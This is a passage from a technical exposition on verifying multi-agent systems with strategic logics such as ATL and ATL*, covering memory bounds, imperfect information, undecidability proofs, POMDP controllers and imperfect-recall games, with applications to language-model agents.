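There are only finitely many machines with k states, so an algorithm could simply try them all. Vester's procedure has three steps:

1. Guess a machine with k states for each member of the coalition.
2. Combine the machines with the game into a single graph, called the product.
3. Check that every path through the product has the required property.

A state of the product consists of a game state and one memory state for each member. The machines determine the members' actions and their next memory states. The other agents may do anything, so the product has an arrow for every outcome their actions can produce. Its paths are exactly the plays that can happen if the coalition uses these machines. With a set S of game states and r members, the number of product states is

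$$|S| \cdot k^r.$$

The waiting game has five states (the start, one wait done, two waits done, won and lost), so its product with a two-state machine has ten. With the machine from the first section, the play visits only four of these: start with memory A, one wait done with A, two waits done with B, and won with B, where it stays. The play never reaches a "lost" state, so the machine wins.

If a coalition's strategies must work from every state that some member cannot distinguish from the actual one, the algorithm repeats the check from each of those states, using the same product.

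For the two robots with the carriage, the check is much easier than the search. The carriage has three positions, and each robot has two possible observations and two actions:

| Memory states per robot | Product states | Pairs of machines to choose from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 16 |
| 2 | 12 | 65,536 |
| 3 | 27 | about 2.2 billion |
| 10 | 300 | about $10^{52}$ |

This is typical of problems in NP. The right machines are a short proof that the answer is "yes". A computer can check them quickly, but finding them may take a very long time.

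An ATL formula can contain one coalition formula inside another. The algorithm starts with the innermost one, finds the states where it is true, and labels them with a new proposition. It then does the same for the next coalition formula. Each step requires answering an NP question, and the number of questions grows polynomially with the size of the input, so the whole problem is in Δ₂ᵖ.

For ATL*, checking the paths is hard even when there is no memory to consider. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* explains why using the empty coalition, which has no strategies to choose between. The formula then holds exactly when every play has a certain temporal property, and checking this is already PSPACE-hard.

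### Why finite memory is not enough

An algorithm could run this procedure for k = 1, then k = 2, and so on. If the coalition has a winning finite-memory strategy, the algorithm will eventually find it. If not, the search goes on forever, because a failure at one k doesn't rule out success at a larger one.

Vester proves that no algorithm can avoid this problem. The proof turns a Turing machine into a game for three players, in which players 1 and 2 form the coalition. They must recite the machine's *configurations*, one symbol per round. A configuration completely describes the machine at one moment: its tape contents, head position and control state.

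Each of them waits for a private signal before starting to recite. Player 3 decides when player 1 gets the signal, and whether player 2 gets it at the same time or one round later. Neither can see the other's signal. The game then checks what they recite, and the coalition loses if it fails:

- If both signals come after round 1, both players must recite the machine's first configuration.
- If both come at the same time later on, the two recitations must be identical.
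- If player 2's signal comes one round later, player 2 must recite the configuration that follows player 1's.

Neither player knows which check applies, so what they recite has to pass all of them. Write $C_1, C_2, C_3, \dots$ for the successive configurations of the Turing machine. The checks then fix the recitations one after another:

| Player 1's signal | Player 2's signal | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
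| after round 1 | after round 1 | both must recite $C_1$ |
| after round 1 | after round 2 | player 2 must recite $C_2$ |
| after round 2 | after round 2 | player 1 must also recite $C_2$ |
| after round 2 | after round 3 | player 2 must recite $C_3$ |

In general, a player whose signal comes after round j must recite $C_j$. A player with perfect recall can always do this by counting the rounds and working out the configuration.

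Players with only k memory states may be unable to win. A player's observation is the same in every round after the signal, so what it recites depends only on its memory state when the signal arrives. A player with k memory states can therefore recite at most k different texts. If the Turing machine ever repeats a configuration, it cycles through the same configurations forever, and the players need only finitely many texts. Otherwise they need infinitely many. The coalition therefore has a winning finite-memory strategy exactly when the Turing machine repeats a configuration.

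No algorithm can decide whether a Turing machine ever repeats a configuration, because such an algorithm could also solve the halting problem, which asks whether a Turing machine ever stops. We can add a step counter to any machine's tape, so that it cannot repeat a configuration while running, and make it keep its last configuration forever once it stops. The modified machine repeats a configuration exactly when the original halts.

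The proof depends on the two players being unable to communicate. If they could, player 1 could always recite $C_1$, and player 2 could recite $C_1$ when the signals came in the same round and $C_2$ when they came a round apart. These two texts would pass every check.

Alur and colleagues had announced undecidability for perfect recall, based on unpublished work by Yannakakis. Other researchers repeated the result for years before Dima and Ţiplea (2011) published a proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. Their game also has a coalition of two players against one opponent, and the coalition can stay safe forever exactly when a given Turing machine never halts.

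Dima and Ţiplea encode a Turing machine configuration across many possible plays of the same length, with one play for each tape cell and others as separators. Neighbouring plays look the same to one of the two players, who must therefore act the same way in both. This passes information about the head from one cell to the next. The strategies the coalition needs are computable, and fairly simple by the standards of computability theory, but the difficulty is in deciding whether they work.

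### What the search can still settle

When the goal is to stay safe, the search over k eventually confirms every case in which finite memory is enough. A second search can confirm every case in which even perfect recall is not enough. The coalition has only finitely many strategies for the first d steps of the game, so an algorithm can try them all, increasing d until every strategy fails. If some strategy stays safe for every d, then König's lemma, a standard result about infinite trees, implies that some strategy stays safe forever. Running both searches in parallel therefore gives an answer for every game except those in which the coalition can stay safe only with infinite memory.

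A coalition never needs infinite memory when its goal is to reach a target. If it can force its way there with perfect recall, then by König's lemma it always arrives within some fixed number of steps, and a finite machine can store everything the agents observe in that time. Deciding whether a coalition can force its way to a target is still undecidable, even for two players with incomparable views against one opponent, as Berthon, Maubert and colleagues (2020) report in *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information*. There is no way to calculate from the game how large a memory bound k to try. If there were, Vester's procedure could decide the problem.

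These difficulties don't arise with a single agent. As in the coin game, the agent can keep track of the set of states the game could be in, and an n-state game has at most $2^n - 1$ such sets. According to Berthon and colleagues, Reif proved that deciding whether one player can reach a target under imperfect information is EXPTIME-complete, and others later extended the method to all ω-regular goals. Verifying one AI agent against an unpredictable environment is therefore decidable without a memory bound, though a small bound can reduce the computation required.

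### How the input states k

Vester's results assume that the input gives k in *unary*, as a row of k strokes. An input with a bound of one million is then at least a million symbols long, so an algorithm that takes polynomial time in k still counts as fast. In binary, one million takes only 20 digits, but the machines are just as large, so their size is exponential in the number of digits in k.

Vester does not cover k written in binary, but upper bounds follow from the same procedure. If k has d binary digits, each machine can have almost $2^d$ memory states, so writing down the guess takes exponential time. This puts the problem for a single ATL coalition formula in NEXPTIME, the exponential-time counterpart of NP. For ATL*, it gives EXPSPACE, where the algorithm's working memory may grow exponentially. A better algorithm might lower these bounds, but the procedure no longer guarantees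 the same complexity as for memoryless strategies. With $k = 2^{20}$, the product for the two robots has about 3.3 trillion states.

The number of contexts that fit in Kimi K3's window, about $10^{5{,}470{,}000}$, is an extreme case. It takes 2.3 megabytes to write in binary, but writing it in unary would take far more strokes than there are atoms in the observable universe, so Vester's complexity results are not useful here. No computer could store a product of that size either.

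A single agent that only has to reach a target or stay safe never needs more than one memory state for each set of possible game states. Since $k = 10^{5{,}470{,}000}$ is about $2^{18{,}160{,}000}$, the bound makes no difference for such an agent in any game with fewer than 18 million states, and we may as well assume perfect recall. This calculation assumes that the agent could use every possible context as a separate memory state, which is very generous to a language model. The argument does not extend to coalitions, because some games need more memory than any given k.

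Vester also fixes the number of agents. Otherwise the factor $k^r$ can grow exponentially. For example, 20 members with two memory states each multiply the number of game states by 1,048,576. The guess consists of only 20 small machines, but the product becomes huge. An algorithm can save space by generating the product's states one at a time instead of storing them all. ATL* then remains in PSPACE, while the upper bound for ATL rises from Δ₂ᵖ to PSPACE.

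### A bound on the last n observations

Limiting memory to n observations also makes verification decidable. Belardinelli and colleagues prove this by building a larger game whose states are the sequences of up to n states of the original game. A strategy with n-bounded recall in the original game is equivalent to a memoryless strategy in the larger one, so an algorithm for memoryless strategies works on the larger game. If n is five, a game with ten states becomes one with up to 111,110 states.

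If n is fixed, the larger game is polynomial in the size of the original. Model checking is then Δ₂ᵖ-complete for ATL and PSPACE-complete for ATL*, again as for memoryless strategies. But n is the exponent of the polynomial, so with a window of 20, the ten-state game grows to more than $10^{20}$ states.

Belardinelli and colleagues place both problems in EXPTIME when n is part of the input, but their argument doesn't quite establish this. The larger game is exponentially large, so an algorithm that uses space polynomial in the size of the game may need exponential space. The construction therefore shows only that the problem for ATL* is in EXPSPACE. This doesn't affect decidability, which was their main concern.

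If a formula with no negated coalition operators is true with n-bounded recall, it remains true with any longer recall, so verifying it under a memory bound also verifies it for perfect recall. A formula that is false with n-bounded recall may become true with longer recall. In the shell game, for example, the Guesser loses with a short window but wins once the window is long enough.

Belardinelli and colleagues add a third truth value so that "no" answers can be lasting too. The formula $\langle\langle A\rangle\rangle\varphi$ is true if $A$ has a bounded-recall strategy that forces $\varphi$, false if the other agents have one that prevents it, and undefined otherwise. An algorithm can then increase the recall bound n until it gets a definite answer, which also holds for perfect recall. It may run forever, because sometimes neither side has a winning strategy. For example, the carriage stays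 where it is exactly when both robots do the same thing. Robot 1 cannot force this and robot 2 cannot prevent it, however much they remember.

### More expressive logics

In ATL, evaluating a new coalition formula discards any strategies chosen earlier. In one of the two logics from 2009, agents can stay committed to their strategies while the formula describes what others could do in response. Belardinelli and colleagues report that model checking this logic with bounded memory is in EXPSPACE, and therefore decidable, even though the logic is more expressive than ATL.

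A memory bound doesn't make *satisfiability* decidable, the problem of whether a formula is true in any game. Troquard and Walther prove in *On satisfiability in ATL with strategy contexts* that this problem is undecidable for the same family of logics, even if all strategies are memoryless. In model checking, a memory bound leaves finitely many strategies because the game is given, whereas satisfiability allows games with any number of states, so even a memoryless strategy can be arbitrarily large. A designer who starts with a specification therefore can't rely on a memory bound to determine whether any system could meet it.

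Strategy Logic lets a formula name strategies and assign them to agents. It can express that a game has a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. In the version of Berthon and colleagues, each strategy comes with its own observations, so a formula can also describe an agent that loses a sensor. With perfect recall, model checking is undecidable in general, since the logic includes ATL*. They restore decidability by requiring strategies named further inside the formula to have observations at least as detailed as those named further outside. The complexity is then a tower of exponentials whose height depends on the structure of the formula.

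*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* adds long-run averages to ATL*, for agents that see the full state. When the requirements concern a single average, model checking is 2EXPTIME-complete for both finite memory and perfect recall, as in ATL* itself, and PSPACE-complete for memoryless strategies. When they concern several averages at once, it is still 2EXPTIME-complete for finite memory, but the problem for perfect recall remains open.

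The paper also shows that a short formula can require a lot of memory. One example is the agent that earns 1 per step at its post and 0 at a checkpoint, which it must visit infinitely often. To average at least $1 - 1/b$, it needs at least b/2 memory states, and b are enough. An average of 0.999999 therefore takes at least 500,000 states, although the number has only six decimal places. An agent with 1,000 memory states cannot average more than 0.9995. A modeller who chooses k without considering the threshold may get a "no" only because k is too small.

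### Keeping perfect recall

A modeller can restrict what the agents see or how long they act, rather than how much they remember. The undecidability proofs rely on two agents who each know something the other doesn't and may have to act on it indefinitely.

One restriction is *hierarchical information*, where the agents can be ranked so that each sees at least as much as those below it. The two robots don't satisfy this, because only robot 1 can tell positions 0 and 1 apart and only robot 2 can tell positions 0 and 2 apart. A system where a supervising agent reads everything its assistants read would satisfy it if the assistants could also be ranked among themselves.

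Berthon and colleagues (2017) prove that model checking ATL* with perfect recall is decidable under hierarchical information, where agents can be ranked by how much they know. The ranking may change during a play, as long as there is one at every moment. Their method evaluates ATL* formulas, from the innermost coalition formula outwards, on any class of structures for which an algorithm can solve the underlying games. The complexity is *nonelementary*, which means that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds it. If strategies are instead limited to k memory states, with k written in unary, the problem is in PSPACE, so bounding memory makes verification far easier where the bound is realistic.

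The second restriction is that all new information must be public, though agents may start with private knowledge, like players holding cards. Belardinelli and colleagues mention that verification is decidable if agents communicate only by broadcasting. The restriction excludes Vester's game, where the signals are private. It doesn't require a ranking, so it can apply to systems in which each agent starts with different knowledge. It would not cover agents that send each other private messages or read separate files.

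Alternatively, the members of a coalition can share all their observations immediately, like the robot and its assistant in the previous section. They then act like a single agent, for which the problem is decidable. The observations of agents outside the coalition don't matter, because the coalition's strategy has to work against everything those agents might do.

The last option limits how long the agents can act. Alechina and Logan (2018), in *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource*, assume that every action uses up at least one unit of a resource that no action can replenish. Their examples include time, a non-rechargeable battery and a satellite's fuel. An agent with b units can act at most b times, so there are only finitely many strategies to consider, even with perfect recall, imperfect information and other resources that the agents can produce without limit.

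The algorithm searches through the coalition's possible actions step by step. Whenever two histories look the same to a member, it requires the same action after both, and it backtracks if that leads to failure. It must therefore store the successful histories found so far, and there can be about $|S|^b$ of them. This puts model checking in EXPSPACE if the input gives b in unary. When the agents see the full state, the algorithm can discard each branch after exploring it, so polynomial space is enough.

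A token budget fits this assumption because every call to a language model uses tokens and the agent cannot add to its budget. The number of steps the budget allows matters more than its size. If each step uses at least 5,000 tokens, an agent with a million tokens can take at most 200 steps. In a game with ten states, that still allows up to $10^{200}$ histories, so the problem is decidable but the algorithm might never finish in practice.

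The budget also changes what a safety guarantee means. In Alechina and Logan's logic, a coalition succeeds in keeping a condition true if the condition holds until the coalition's resources run out. It can do this by choosing an action that needs more resources than it has, which ends the play. An agent that has to keep a valve closed would pass this test even if the valve opened as soon as the agent ran out of tokens. For a longer guarantee, the modeller has to include what happens after the agent stops, for instance by adding a mechanism that keeps the valve closed without it.

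## What changes when strategies or environments are random?

Random choices can partly make up for missing memory, but random environments make verification harder. Even for a single agent, no algorithm can decide in general whether the agent can succeed with more than a given probability. This remains true if the agent's memory must be finite, but the problem becomes decidable if the memory is limited to k states for some fixed k.

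### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver who must leave the highway at the second exit to get home. Getting home is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both exits he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same to him, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

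With neither memory nor randomness, he earns 0 if he always exits and 1 if he always continues. If he instead continues with probability p at each intersection, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up in the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is

$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

His expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. With two memory states he earns the full 4, because he can continue in state A, move to state B, and exit there.

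The driver has to draw at random again at each intersection. If he tossed a coin once to choose between "always exit", which earns 0, and "always continue", which earns 1, his expected payoff would be an average of the two. A language model that samples its output draws again at each step. If its context is the same at both intersections and its temperature is zero, it has to do the same thing at both.

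Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomizing can help a lone agent only if the agent can face the same situation twice in one play without noticing, which they call *absentmindedness*. For a machine with k states, this means receiving the same observation twice while in the same memory state. This never happens if the observations include the step number, so some deterministic machine then does at least as well as any random one of the same size.

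The example is also known for an apparent paradox. Suppose the driver plans to continue with probability 2/3 and arrives at an intersection. Over many trips, he reaches the first intersection three times for every two times he reaches the second, so he believes he is at the first with probability 0.6. If he now chooses a new probability of continuing for both intersections, 1/3 looks better than 2/3, although he has learned nothing new. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that planning and acting involve different considerations but are consistent. At an intersection, he can decide only what to do there. If he assumes he continues with probability 2/3 at the other one, exiting earns 0.4 · 4 = 1.6 and continuing earns 0.6 · 2 + 0.4 · 1 = 1.6, so he has no reason to change his plan.

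### When a coin can replace memory

An agent that keeps returning to a junction and must take both branches infinitely often needs one bit of memory to alternate between them, as in an example from *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder*. If it tosses a coin each time instead, it needs no memory and will take both infinitely often with probability 1.

Chatterjee, De Alfaro and Henzinger (2004) prove in *Trading memory for randomness* that if the agent sees the full state and faces only chance, a randomised memoryless strategy is optimal for every Muller goal. They also show that in games with both chance and an opponent, such strategies are enough to win with probability 1 if the goal is *upward-closed*, meaning that visiting more states infinitely often can never turn a win into a loss.

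The letter game in which Eve needs n! memory states isn't upward-closed, and randomizing her replies doesn't help her. If Adam picks only the letter a, her highest repeated reply has to be 1, so without memory she must always reply 1 to a. The same is true of b. If Adam instead alternates between a and b, she still replies only 1 and loses, because her highest repeated reply has to be 2.

Randomness is also a poor substitute for counting. Suppose the driver's home is at the 17th exit and everywhere else is worth nothing. Without memory, his best strategy is to continue with probability 16/17 at each exit, which gets him home 2.2 per cent of the time. With 17 memory states, he can count the exits and always get home.

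*Strategy Synthesis for Multi-dimensional Quantitative Objectives* (2012) shows that randomizing can't in general replace memory when an agent has to keep several energy levels from running out. Some goals do require randomizing, however much memory the agent has. If an agent must choose once between earning 2 euros and earning 2 dollars, it can earn an expected 1 euro and 1 dollar by tossing a coin, but no deterministic strategy achieves this, even with infinite memory.

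A coin gives a weaker guarantee than memory, because it could come up heads forever, even though this has probability zero. The coalition formulas in the previous sections require success on every play. Randomness doesn't help meet that requirement, because if a random machine succeeds on every play, so does the deterministic machine we get by fixing one of its possible actions and next memory states in each situation. Randomness can help only if the requirement is about the probability of success instead.

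Randomness can also help identical copies that cannot communicate. The two deterministic copies can never move the carriage, but if each instead pushes with probability 1/2, then half the time exactly one pushes, and the carriage eventually reaches every position with probability 1. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a recommendation system that runs separately on many phones for a day. If all the copies deterministically show the same content, the system learns very little.

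### Hidden states and beliefs

The driver's problem is a small *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). A POMDP has an initial state and finite sets of states, actions and observations. For each state and action, it gives the probability of every next state. The agent sees only an observation that depends on the state. Some versions also have random observations or a reward at each step.

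A *finite-state controller* is a machine with k memory states that acts in a POMDP. The definition in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) is deterministic and matches Vester's machine. A randomised controller has probabilities in place of fixed outputs:

$$G(a \mid m, o), \qquad T(m' \mid m, o, a).$$

The update function now needs the action a as an input, because m and o no longer determine it.

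*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) describes a language-model agent as a randomised POMDP strategy that chooses actions based on a text version of the history.

An agent that has to reach a target in a game without probabilities can work with the set of states the game could be in. If the game involves probabilities, the agent may need its *belief*, the probability of each state given everything it has observed. Suppose a machine part is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and a test gives the right result 80 per cent of the time. Each "sound" result multiplies the odds that the part is sound by 4, and each "faulty" result divides them by 4. After d more "sound" than "faulty" results, the odds are $4^d$ to 1.

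Since d can be any whole number, infinitely many beliefs are possible, and no finite controller can track them all. But the agent may not need to, because a controller that stops counting at 5 in either direction has only 11 memory states, and by then the odds are already 1,024 to 1.

In other tasks, one bit too few is expensive. Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, consider an agent that tracks an object moving around a circle with K positions. It earns 1 at each step if it names the current position. With probability q it sees the position, and otherwise it sees only how far the object has just moved. A reward t steps ahead counts only $\gamma^t$ as much as one now, for some γ below 1. If the agent has B bits of memory and $2^B$ divides K, even the best controller falls short of perfect recall by

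$$\frac{\gamma(1-q)}{1-\gamma}\left(1 - \frac{2^B}{K}\right).$$

With 1,024 positions, q = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, an agent with perfect recall earns 100, and so does one with ten bits of memory. An agent with nine bits earns about 45 less, and one with eight bits earns about 67 less.

### Why finite memory does not help with thresholds

The *threshold problem* is to decide whether some strategy reaches a target with probability greater than a given λ. *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2024) credits Madani, Hanks and Condon with showing that maximising the probability of reaching a target in a POMDP is undecidable.

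*What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) reports that the threshold problem is undecidable even if all states look the same, so that a strategy is a fixed sequence of actions. An approximate answer can also be impossible to compute. Even if we know that either some sequence succeeds with probability at least 99 per cent or none succeeds with probability above 1 per cent, no algorithm can always tell which is the case.

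Verifying a single agent is decidable in games without probabilities, but adding probabilities can make it undecidable because the agent may then have infinitely many beliefs.

Requiring finite memory makes no difference to the threshold problem. If a strategy reaches the target with a probability greater than λ, its probability of doing so exceeds λ within some finite number of steps, so finite memory is enough. An algorithm can therefore confirm that such a strategy exists by trying larger and larger controllers, but no algorithm can always confirm that none exists. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) notes that the minimal memory a POMDP requires is also undecidable.

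If k is fixed, the problem becomes decidable. Berthon and colleagues report that it is NP-complete for deterministic controllers and ETR-complete for randomised ones. ETR, the existential theory of the reals, contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It lies between NP and PSPACE.

### Succeeding with probability 1

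Finite memory does help with the question of whether an agent can succeed with probability 1. The usual way to state the goal is as a *parity* condition, which numbers the states and requires the smallest number that comes up infinitely often to be even. Every ω-regular goal can take this form. For parity goals, the results are:

| Question | Finite memory | Unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|
| Probability 1, only chance | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
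| Probability 1, chance and a fully informed opponent | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
| Probability above a threshold | undecidable | undecidable |

The first and last rows come from Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues proved the finite-memory result in the second row in *The Complexity of Partial-observation Stochastic Parity Games With Finite-memory Strategies* (2014). Both papers have the same results for succeeding with a probability above zero, the case that most easily shows why finite memory matters.

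Suppose a metal press is hot after each use. At each step it cools down with probability 1/2, but the agent can't see whether it has. Using the press while it is hot destroys it, and the agent must use it infinitely often. After n steps of waiting, the press is still hot with probability $2^{-n}$. A deterministic machine with k states can wait at most k steps before each use, so it always takes a risk of at least $2^{-k}$ and eventually destroys the press with probability 1. An agent with perfect recall can wait two steps, then three, then four and so on. Its chance of never destroying the press is

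$$\left(1-\tfrac14\right)\left(1-\tfrac18\right)\left(1-\tfrac1{16}\right)\cdots \approx 0.58.$$

The undecidability proofs rely on strategies with infinite memory. When only finite memory is allowed, an algorithm only has to consider strategies up to a certain memory size. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol prove that if any finite-memory strategy succeeds with probability 1 in a POMDP with |S| states and d priorities (the numbers in the parity condition), then one with at most $2^{3d|S|}$ memory states does. For ten states and two priorities, that is $2^{60}$, or about a billion billion. They also show that remembering only the set of states it could be in is sometimes not enough for the agent to succeed, even if it can randomise.

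This is consistent with Vester's theorem that verification remains undecidable when memory is finite but has no fixed limit. Vester's proof needs two partners who each receive a private signal, and in the stochastic game only one player on the agent's side lacks information.

In their proof, Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues replace every chance event with a short exchange between the opponent and a new player who helps the agent. The opponent and the helper both see the full state. The agent has a finite-memory strategy that wins the original game with probability 1 exactly when it has one that, combined with a strategy for the helper, always wins the new game. Because the helper sees at least as much as the agent, their information is hierarchical, which also makes verification decidable in games without probabilities. The replacement doesn't work for infinite memory, because an agent can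 then keep making its risks smaller, as with the press.

What the opponent can see also matters. Even an opponent who sees nothing can make a lucky guess and defeat a strategy that has to succeed on every play. If the strategy only has to succeed with probability 1, such a guess defeats it only when the guess has positive probability. When both players see only part of the state, the problem is undecidable if the opponent has unlimited memory. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues left open the case where the opponent's memory is also finite.

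A modeller can restrict how long the agent remains uncertain instead of restricting its memory. In *Revelations*, Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024) study POMDPs in which the agent eventually learns the exact state with probability 1. They give exact algorithms for two classes of these POMDPs. The algorithms track which states are possible, but not their probabilities.

### Finding a controller with k states

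To find a controller with a given k, Junges and colleagues treat its probabilities as unknowns. The POMDP and the controller together then form a *parametric Markov chain*, whose transition probabilities are formulas in those unknowns. Finding a controller that meets a specification is equivalent to finding values for the unknowns that make the chain meet it, so software that finds such values can also be used to find controllers.

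For the absent-minded driver with two memory states, let x be the probability of continuing in state A, y the probability of continuing in state B, and m the probability of moving from A to B after the first intersection. The expected payoff is

$$x\,\bigl[\,m(4-3y) + (1-m)(4-3x)\,\bigr].$$

The best values are x = 1, m = 1 and y = 0, which give a payoff of 4. But a method that improves the controller in small steps may never find them. Suppose it reaches x = 2/3, m = 0 and y = 1. The driver then never enters state B and earns 4/3. Entering B occasionally would lower his payoff, because in B he always continues to the motel, and changing y has no effect while he never enters B. The method is stuck, although a controller of the same size can earn 4. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* lists such local optima as a key limitation of controllers with fixed memory, along with their sensitivity to the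 choice of k.

Another approach searches through sets of controllers. In *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2022), an outer stage chooses a set of candidates and an inner stage explores it. For several models, this method found smaller controllers than earlier methods did. *Search and Explore* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2023) combines this search with a method that calculates a controller from a finite part of the belief space. Each method uses the controllers that the other finds. The combination produced substantially better controllers in less time and with less computer memory.

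All this assumes that the POMDP is accurate. A controller that is optimal for one model may do badly if the probabilities are slightly different. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) looks for a controller that does well in the worst case among a set of POMDPs. Its guarantee covers the real system only if that system is in the set. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies deep reinforcement learning to the same kind of model.

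Kutay and colleagues choose the memory states directly in their method, RECAP, where each state stands for a typical belief. After each observation, the controller updates the stored belief, picks an action, predicts the next belief and replaces that prediction with one of the typical beliefs. The method is designed to assign beliefs to different memory states when confusing them would lead to a bad action. On 11 benchmark problems, RECAP outperformed other ways of representing the past with the same amount of memory.

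### Games with forgetful players

In an *imperfect-recall game*, the rules determine what a player forgets, whereas a controller can choose what to store. Such a game is a finite tree of positions, some of which a player can't tell apart even though it once had the information to do so. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues give several reasons to model AI agents this way. For example, a designer may want an agent to forget private data, or a tester may run an agent in a simulation that the deployed copy doesn't remember.

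An algorithm can find a single player's best strategy in polynomial time if the player has perfect recall. With imperfect recall, the expected payoff is a polynomial in the player's probabilities, like the absent-minded driver's 4p − 3p². Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues show that every polynomial can arise as an expected payoff, so finding the best strategy is as hard as maximising polynomials. Deciding whether the player can get at least a given expected payoff is ETR-complete, or NP-complete if the algorithm may make a small error.

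When players can forget, a game with several players may have no *Nash equilibrium*, where nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a forgetful penalty taker. She picks left or right before the whistle and again just before kicking, when she no longer remembers her first choice. She scores only if her two choices match and the goalkeeper jumps the other way. If she favours one side, the goalkeeper will jump there. If both players choose each side half the time, her choices often fail to match, and she would do better to pick the same side every time. Deciding whether a game like this has an equilibrium, up to a small error, is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a nondeterministic polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an NP oracle.

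More memory can be harmful when there are other players. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) contains a game in which both players do worse if one of them gets perfect recall.

The difficulty also shows up in practice. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 61 one-player problems, including some about privacy and about testing agents in simulation. Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best solution if it finishes, failed on all but tiny ones. The paper therefore looks for strategies that no small change improves to first order. Regret matching, which shifts probability towards actions that would have done better so far, often found them orders of magnitude faster than gradient descent. But these strategies can be far from the best, like the driver's two-state controller that earns only 4/3.

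According to *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025), polynomial-time algorithms exist for games in which a player loses information only by forgetting its own actions. Any game without absentmindedness can be converted to this form, but the conversion can't always be efficient unless P = NP.

### Short rules in random systems

Berthon, Katoen and colleagues extend natural strategies, which are ordered lists of rules, to games with chance. Their formula $\langle\langle C\rangle\rangle_k^{\ge d}\varphi$ means that coalition C has rules of size at most k that make φ true with probability at least d, whatever the other agents do. In one example, a voter can use a short list of rules to check, with probability at least 0.9, whether the system recorded the right signature for her vote.

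A strategy's rules can be deterministic or choose actions at random. For ATL-style goals, Berthon and colleagues prove that model checking is Δ₂ᵖ-complete with deterministic rules and in EXPSPACE with random ones. For ATL*-style goals, their upper bounds are 2NEXPTIME (nondeterministic doubly exponential time) with deterministic rules and 3EXPSPACE (triply exponential space) with random ones.

The Δ₂ᵖ result is convincing for rules about the current state. Once the algorithm has guessed such rules, only chance and the other agents' choices can still affect the outcome, and it can calculate the worst-case probability in polynomial time. The paper claims the same result for rules about the past, but its proof doesn't account for the memory needed to follow them. A short rule can require a huge number of memory states, as the monitor for errors 20 steps ago does, and the calculation would have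 to include them all.

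## Is a memory bound a safe assumption about an opponent?

It is risky to assume a memory bound on an agent we want to guard against, because an attacker with eleven memory states might be able to force harm even if one with ten can't. The same assumption is cautious when we make it about an agent whose success we want to guarantee. If a controller with ten memory states can keep a system safe, a controller with more memory can too.

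### Which side the bound limits

In ATL, $\langle\langle A\rangle\rangle G\,\mathit{safe}$ means that coalition A can keep a system safe, where G stands for "always". For the formula to be true, the coalition must have a strategy that works whatever the other agents do. A bound of k memory states therefore limits only the coalition, and the guarantee holds against opponents with any amount of memory.

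A designer who assumes too little memory for a controller may reject a safe system, but one who assumes too much may approve a system that relies on memory the real controller doesn't have. Language models recall less reliably as their context windows fill, so a modeller should choose a low memory bound k for a model that has to keep something safe.

For an attacker, the errors are reversed. Suppose a vault opens only if someone waits k − 1 rounds and then goes. This takes k memory states, so an analyst who underestimates the attacker's memory by one state will wrongly call the vault secure. The attacker may also have more memory than its design suggests, for instance if it can save notes to a file.

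With F for "eventually", C for the controller and B for the attacker, the four possible claims are:

| Claim verified with k memory states | Formula | If that agent has more memory |
|---|---|---|
| The controller can keep the system safe | $\langle\langle C\rangle\rangle G\,\mathit{safe}$ | still true |
| The controller can't keep it safe | $\neg\langle\langle C\rangle\rangle G\,\mathit{safe}$ | may become false |
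| The attacker can force harm | $\langle\langle B\rangle\rangle F\,\mathit{harm}$ | still true |
| The attacker can't force harm | $\neg\langle\langle B\rangle\rangle F\,\mathit{harm}$ | may become false |

### Which formulas survive extra memory

Belardinelli and colleagues prove a general version of this for n-bounded recall. They call a formula *existential* if it combines facts, negated facts and coalition operators $\langle\langle A\rangle\rangle$ using "and", "or" and the temporal operators, with no negation in front of a coalition operator. A *universal* formula has $\neg\langle\langle A\rangle\rangle\neg$ in place of each $\langle\langle A\rangle\rangle$, which means that A can't avoid something. Let m ≤ n, where n may be infinite. Then:

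- an existential formula that is true with m-bounded recall is also true with n-bounded recall;
- a universal formula that is false with m-bounded recall is also false with n-bounded recall.

To prove the first part, suppose $\langle\langle A\rangle\rangle\psi$ is true with m-bounded recall, and let $f$ be the rule that one member of A follows. With the longer window, that member can use the rule

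$$g(o_1, \dots, o_j) = f(o_{j-m+1}, \dots, o_j),$$

which ignores all but the last m observations. (If there are fewer than m, it uses them all.) The members then act exactly as before, so the same plays are possible. If ψ contains no further coalition operators, it still holds on all of them.

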